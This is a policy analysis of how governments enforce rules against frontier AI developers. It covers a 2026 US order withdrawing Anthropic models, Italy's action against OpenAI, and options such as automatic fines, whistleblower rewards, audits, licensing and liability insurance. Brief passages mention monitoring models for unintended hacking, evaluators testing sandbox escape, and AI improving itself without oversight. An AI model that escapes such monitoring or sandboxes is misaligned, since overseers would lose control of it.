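Political backing helped the American government decide faster. About a day passed between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter, while the Garante took ten days to respond to the leak. Backing had less effect on how quickly the companies obeyed. A clear legal order with a credible penalty was enough to make OpenAI block its Italian users almost immediately, even though Italy's deputy prime minister disagreed with the regulator.

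The larger difference was in force. The Garante's action affected one country, while Lutnick's order cut off every customer in the world, including users in British hospitals, from two models on a legal theory that specialists doubted. Without the president's backing, an agency would probably not have taken that risk, because a company worth more than $900 billion could have fought it in court and in Congress. Anthropic had already shown in the supply-chain case that it would sue this government. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing customers every day the models were offline, so a quick settlement was worth more to it than a legal victory months later.

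The three cases rank differently on fairness. The Garante acted before hearing OpenAI, as authorities often do in an emergency, but within two weeks it had published its demands and a deadline. Ofcom announced which of X's duties it was investigating. Anthropic had to find out in private talks what it would take to get its models back on the market. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, accepts that governments may need to stop dangerous releases but calls the Anthropic decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

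A regulator with weak political backing can also be wrong. OpenAI challenged the Garante's fine before an independent judge and won, and critics could say that the Garante's restriction was just as hasty. But a restriction that lasts only a few weeks will usually be over before a court can judge it, whoever imposed it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal AI law, would have an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend his reasons to a judge by 15 June. The Commission's power to withdraw a model under the AI Act comes with more procedure, but the Commission has never used it.

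Other companies quickly learned from the June order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved, but that it did not want such reviews to become permanent. The request weakens the claim that the administration was interested only in punishing Anthropic, and OpenAI's response resembles the effect that fining one paper mill has on neighbouring mills. However, the mills could read in their permits what the regulator expected, while an AI developer in June 2026 could learn only that it should ask the White House first.

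The order may also have discouraged people from reporting problems. It came after a company told officials about a weakness it had found in a partner's product. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI laboratories might become less open with the government about their models. Researchers have a reason to report fewer flaws if they come to expect that reporting a small one can shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

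## Can enforcement be made less dependent on political favour?

In Washington and Brussels, the people who decide whether to sanction a frontier developer may have their own reasons to spare it or pursue it. Legislators can set part of that decision by formula or hand it to a court, an auditor, an insurer or a member of the public. All of these approaches have been tried in other industries, but most are still only proposals for AI, so the best evidence comes from power stations, hospitals, banks and drug companies.

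### Sanctions that follow automatically

A statute can fix the penalty for a breach in advance, so that officials have nothing to decide once the breach is established. Congress did this in 1990 with the Acid Rain Program. A power station needed an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted. A station that fell short owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for each ton not covered, and lost allowances from its next year's supply. Allowances mostly cost a few hundred dollars or less, so complying was much cheaper than paying the penalty, and nearly every station complied. No prosecutor had to bring a case, so a company had nobody to lobby for leniency.

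The program relied on meters in the chimneys. AI laboratories have no such meters, so an automatic penalty would mostly suit simple breaches such as a late incident report. If the law charged 0.1 percent of annual turnover for each day a report was late, the hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion would owe $20 million a day. After eight days it would owe more than the $154 million it gained by skipping a safety test.

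Even when penalties are automatic, political pressure can influence whoever declares the breach. Under EU budget rules adopted in 2011, the Commission can recommend fining a eurozone government with an excessive deficit, and the fine takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. In 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, although both had clearly missed their targets, and the other governments agreed. An AI developer facing automatic penalties might also decide that fewer of its incidents meet the legal definition.

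### Fees and protected terms

A regulator funded by a levy does not need an annual budget vote, and a head with a fixed term has less reason to fear dismissal. Together, a levy and a fixed term remove the two threats that have most often restrained the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A levy of 0.1 percent on the same developer would raise $20 million a year, enough for 100 specialists at $200,000 each.

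The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows that independent funding does not protect an enforcer whose head does not want to spend the money. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police lenders. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than from Congress, and the president could remove its director only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. In February 2025 the president's new acting director told staff to stop nearly all work and declined to request the next instalment of money. That July, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half.

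Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the FTC, fixed terms have protected few American enforcers from dismissal. They still protect enforcers in Europe, where Italy's data protection authority ignored a deputy prime minister's complaints about its order against ChatGPT.

Levies create a different problem in an industry with so few companies. If five developers paid equal shares and one left, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers would know this when they considered a ban. The state could avoid this problem by collecting the levy itself and guaranteeing the regulator a fixed sum.

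### Lawsuits that need no official's permission

Private parties can also sue AI companies. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The injunction would also stop work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

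The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The state's attorney general made similar claims against OpenAI four days later. No politician had to approve the groups' case, and none can order them to drop it.

The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. Voters added that condition after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a case brought by a doctors' association against the health insurer Aetna. The AI companies can reply that at least some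 of these groups exist to campaign about AI.

Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The complaint also cites a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The remedy is the weakest part of the case. A new model may be better at mathematics but worse at hacking than its predecessor, so a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. The judge would also be setting policy for a national industry under a state law on business practices, while developers outside the case continued as before. If the groups win anything, a narrower order seems more likely. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion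 was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. There seems to have been no ruling in the nonprofits' case by early December.

Private plaintiffs can bring a case when the state is reluctant to, but they cannot collect the civil penalties that the attorney general can. They may also choose cases for publicity, or settle on terms that help them more than the public.

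### Paying whistleblowers

The US False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government sue on the government's behalf. The company may have to repay three times the loss, and the whistleblower usually keeps between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. The Justice Department reported recoveries of more than $2.9 billion in the year to September 2024, including more than $2.4 billion from cases that whistleblowers had started.

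If the department declines to join a case, the whistleblower can continue alone, so an official cannot stop the case by doing nothing. But the department can ask a court to dismiss it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should nearly always grant such requests. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these private suits are unconstitutional because they take over the president's power to enforce the law. The ruling went to appeal.

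The best-known study of corporate whistleblowing, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), supports rewarding whistleblowers. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the main financial regulator 7 percent. In healthcare, where rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent, against 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so money may not explain the whole gap. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

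Rewards for whistleblowers could encourage employees of AI laboratories to disclose evidence that only they have. Rewards would also make it harder for politicians to quietly stop a case, because someone outside the government would have the documents and a financial interest in pursuing the case. The False Claims Act itself would apply only if a developer had cheated the government, for example by lying about safety tests to win a federal contract.

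The whistleblower's reward depends on the size of the penalty. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks but does not pay them. If it paid 20 percent of its $1 million maximum penalty, the reward would be $200,000, which would not compensate a researcher who gave up valuable shares and perhaps a career. Under the AI Act, 20 percent of the hypothetical developer's $600 million maximum would be $120 million, enough to attract false accusations as well as true ones.

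### Auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it.
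4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also sets no common testing method. A company can therefore choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow question and ignore the answer.

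In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explained that the FTC could treat a broken public commitment as deception. It therefore matters whether the accord's wording commits the companies to anything. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, objects in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord mostly relies on "believe" and "should". But a later passage, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, states that the companies "are committed to doing this".

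That would leave enforcement to an agency whose members the president can dismiss. State attorneys general could make the same argument under their own consumer protection laws, as California already does about OpenAI's earlier assurances. An accord that the federal government designed as self-regulation could give the states another promise to enforce, although companies would argue that one page of general language promises nothing specific.

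Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants also cut their pollution.

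ARI's blueprint for a federal AI law contains similar protections. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Government examiners would do all the auditing at first, because ARI sees no healthy market for private auditors yet. If such a market emerged, a developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would eventually assign a second. A marked difference between the two auditors' findings would prompt a review.

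Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke and waste water against numerical limits, but an AI auditor has to judge whether a sandbox is secure enough, which leaves more room for honest disagreement and for favours. Illinois now requires outside audits, but even an honest auditor can only report problems, and someone else still has to act on them.

### Promises that a court can enforce

A court-enforceable undertaking is a company's written promise, which a judge can order it to keep. Australia's competition regulator has been able to accept such undertakings since 1993. If a company breaks one, the regulator only has to prove that it did so, without arguing again about whether the original conduct was wrong.

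An enforcer with political backing can obtain a promise that its successors can use when they have less backing. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. It paid no fine but accepted an order not to do it again. Seven years later it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

An agency's later leaders have to be willing to use its enforcement powers. In 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against the AI company Rytr on its own. If a court had issued the order, the FTC would have needed a judge's agreement to cancel it, although judges rarely insist on keeping an order that neither side wants.

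Companies may also promise only what they had planned to do anyway. In Martin's government work, the law required his agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, which suggests a standard for judging such promises. "We will maintain robust internal controls" does not meet it, but a promise that a named outside evaluator will try to break out of the sandbox before any test without safeguards would, because a judge could find out whether the evaluator had tried.

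### Proving safety before release

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe. The developer has to produce the evidence, and an official who needs more time can wait. Political hesitation therefore works against the developer, rather than in its favour as it does with an ordinary sanction.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only a weak form of this power in September 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law gave the agency 60 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could start selling the drug. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, thought the safety evidence was poor. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days began again. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. Late in 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth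 defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a drug until the FDA had approved it.

Drug regulators could ask for clinical trials, but no equivalent exists for general-purpose AI models. A strict licensing authority might therefore approve nothing, while a lenient one might approve any model with enough paperwork. A licence to release a model would also not cover a developer's internal tests, whereas ARI's blueprint would cover internal use as well.

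Licensing makes enforcement more dependent on political favour if the criteria are secret. ARI says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company that doesn't know the criteria has more reason to please the White House than to improve its safety tests.

### Liability insurance

Insurance can make developers pay for the risks they create without any official having to decide to punish them. If a developer has to insure against the harm its models might do, the insurer's own money is at risk, so it may inspect the company, demand safeguards and charge more if it finds none.

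The obvious objection to insurance is that a company may take less care once someone else pays for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's pressure for safety outweighs this effect. This is most likely where a company would otherwise take too little care, for instance because a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm bystanders, because customers push a company to fix a faulty product but nobody in the market pushes it to protect bystanders.

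Trout does not think a useful insurance market will appear by itself. Insurers have sometimes underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet this requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only its owner. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but would presumably gain from more demand for AI cover.

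An insurer may have to raise its premium a lot to deter a developer from skipping a safety test. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 billion and the insurer thinks that skipping the test raises the yearly chance of a full payout from 0.5 to 1 percent. The fair premium rises by $50 million, to $100 million. The hypothetical developer gained $154 million by skipping the test, so it would still skip it. The premium would cancel that gain only if the insurer believed the test reduced the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, and no insurer has the accident data to know that.

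American nuclear plants have been required to carry insurance since 1957. Each site has a policy of about $500 million, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability beyond that amount. An AI catastrophe could be far larger. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in a filing on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. Insurance could make developers more careful about disasters costing billions, but insurers can't price the risk of civilisation ending.

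### Who could stop a sanction under federal proposals?

By mid-November 2026 Congress had not regulated frontier AI. Three proposals illustrate its options. ARI's blueprint would give a federal regulator power to set minimum standards, examine developers and penalise them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced model, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Hawley and senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue over defects.

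| Proposal | Who starts or imposes a sanction | Who could block or soften it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody under the accord itself; the FTC or states might allege deception | The president, for the FTC |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator, possibly the Commerce Department | The president, through the regulator's leaders; courts, for emergency orders |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Federal officials | The president, through those officials |
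| AI LEAD Act | Injured people, states or the US attorney general | Judges; plaintiffs who settle |

Enforcement of the AI LEAD Act would depend least on the president, because he could stop only one of the three kinds of plaintiff from suing. But somebody usually has to suffer harm before suing, so the Act would do little about a dangerous test that happened to cause no harm.

ARI's blueprint covers such tests but concentrates power. It suggests the Commerce Department, which the president controls directly, as a possible regulator. Two features would limit the damage if the president told the department to be lenient. Minimum standards could never fall below a level already set, and complying with federal rules would give no immunity under state law, so California could still sue. If the department and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they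 resolved it, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate quickly.

### The case against insulated regulators

In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency still had the independence and caution that had kept thalidomide off the market, but people were dying while it reviewed drugs that might have helped them. Within weeks, it announced faster procedures. Political pressure improved the agency's decisions, and a fully insulated FDA could have ignored that pressure.

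Officials are blamed more for approving something that kills people than for delays that harm patients, because the victims of a delay are rarely identified. An AI regulator insulated from politics would have the same reason to refuse approval. It might block a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and the victims of the next attack on a hospital would never know that the model might have prevented it.

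A regulator protected from politicians could be wrong for a long time, because knowledge about frontier AI changes within months while its officials may serve for seven years. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, those officials could write a rule that appears general but hits one company they dislike, and voters could not remove them. Protection from politicians would not keep them from growing too close to the industry either.

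Critics can add that insulation fails when an enforcer needs it. The consumer bureau lost its protection within fifteen years because a president, a court and a Congress each removed part of it. A regulator that took a popular AI model away from hundreds of millions of people without any political support would probably not last that long. Insulation can protect a single unpopular decision from political interference, but it cannot replace public belief that the regulator's work is worthwhile.

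These are good reasons to avoid a regulator that is accountable to nobody. They are weaker objections to private lawsuits, whistleblower rewards and independent audits, which give nobody new power to impose penalties on their own authority. A judge still has to agree with the plaintiff, and an auditor's report can embarrass a lenient regulator as easily as a harsh one. Politicians can keep control of general policy while losing the ability to suppress a particular case.

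### Thresholds, reasons, appeals and time limits

The main safeguards against a mistaken or vindictive enforcer also protect against one that does favours. Published thresholds let a developer see in advance what will lead to enforcement. ARI's blueprint would apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish the test results at which it would stop developing or deploying a model. A company would find it hard to call a halt arbitrary if it had set the condition itself, and the federal minimum should keep it from choosing a condition that would never be triggered. Thresholds become outdated, and a developer can design a model to fall just below them, so ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule.

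An authority that must give written reasons has to commit to an explanation. In the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials gave at least five explanations. If the law had required them to present their evidence to a judge, in a closed hearing where it was secret, they would have had to choose those they could support. Under ARI's plan, a court could uphold an emergency order only on substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

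Appeals correct mistakes, but a rich company can also use them to postpone a sanction for years. ARI proposes keeping the emergency order in force while a court decides quickly, and letting it lapse if the court has not ruled within a fixed period. The time limit protects developers from a temporary ban that never ends, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to slow the hearing down, unless the court can extend the period when the company causes the delay.

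ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A sunset clause makes a regulator justify itself to elected politicians, but it also makes it easier for industry to remove. Companies that want to abolish a regulator normally need a majority in Congress and the president's signature, but in the ninth year they would only need to prevent a vote on renewal.
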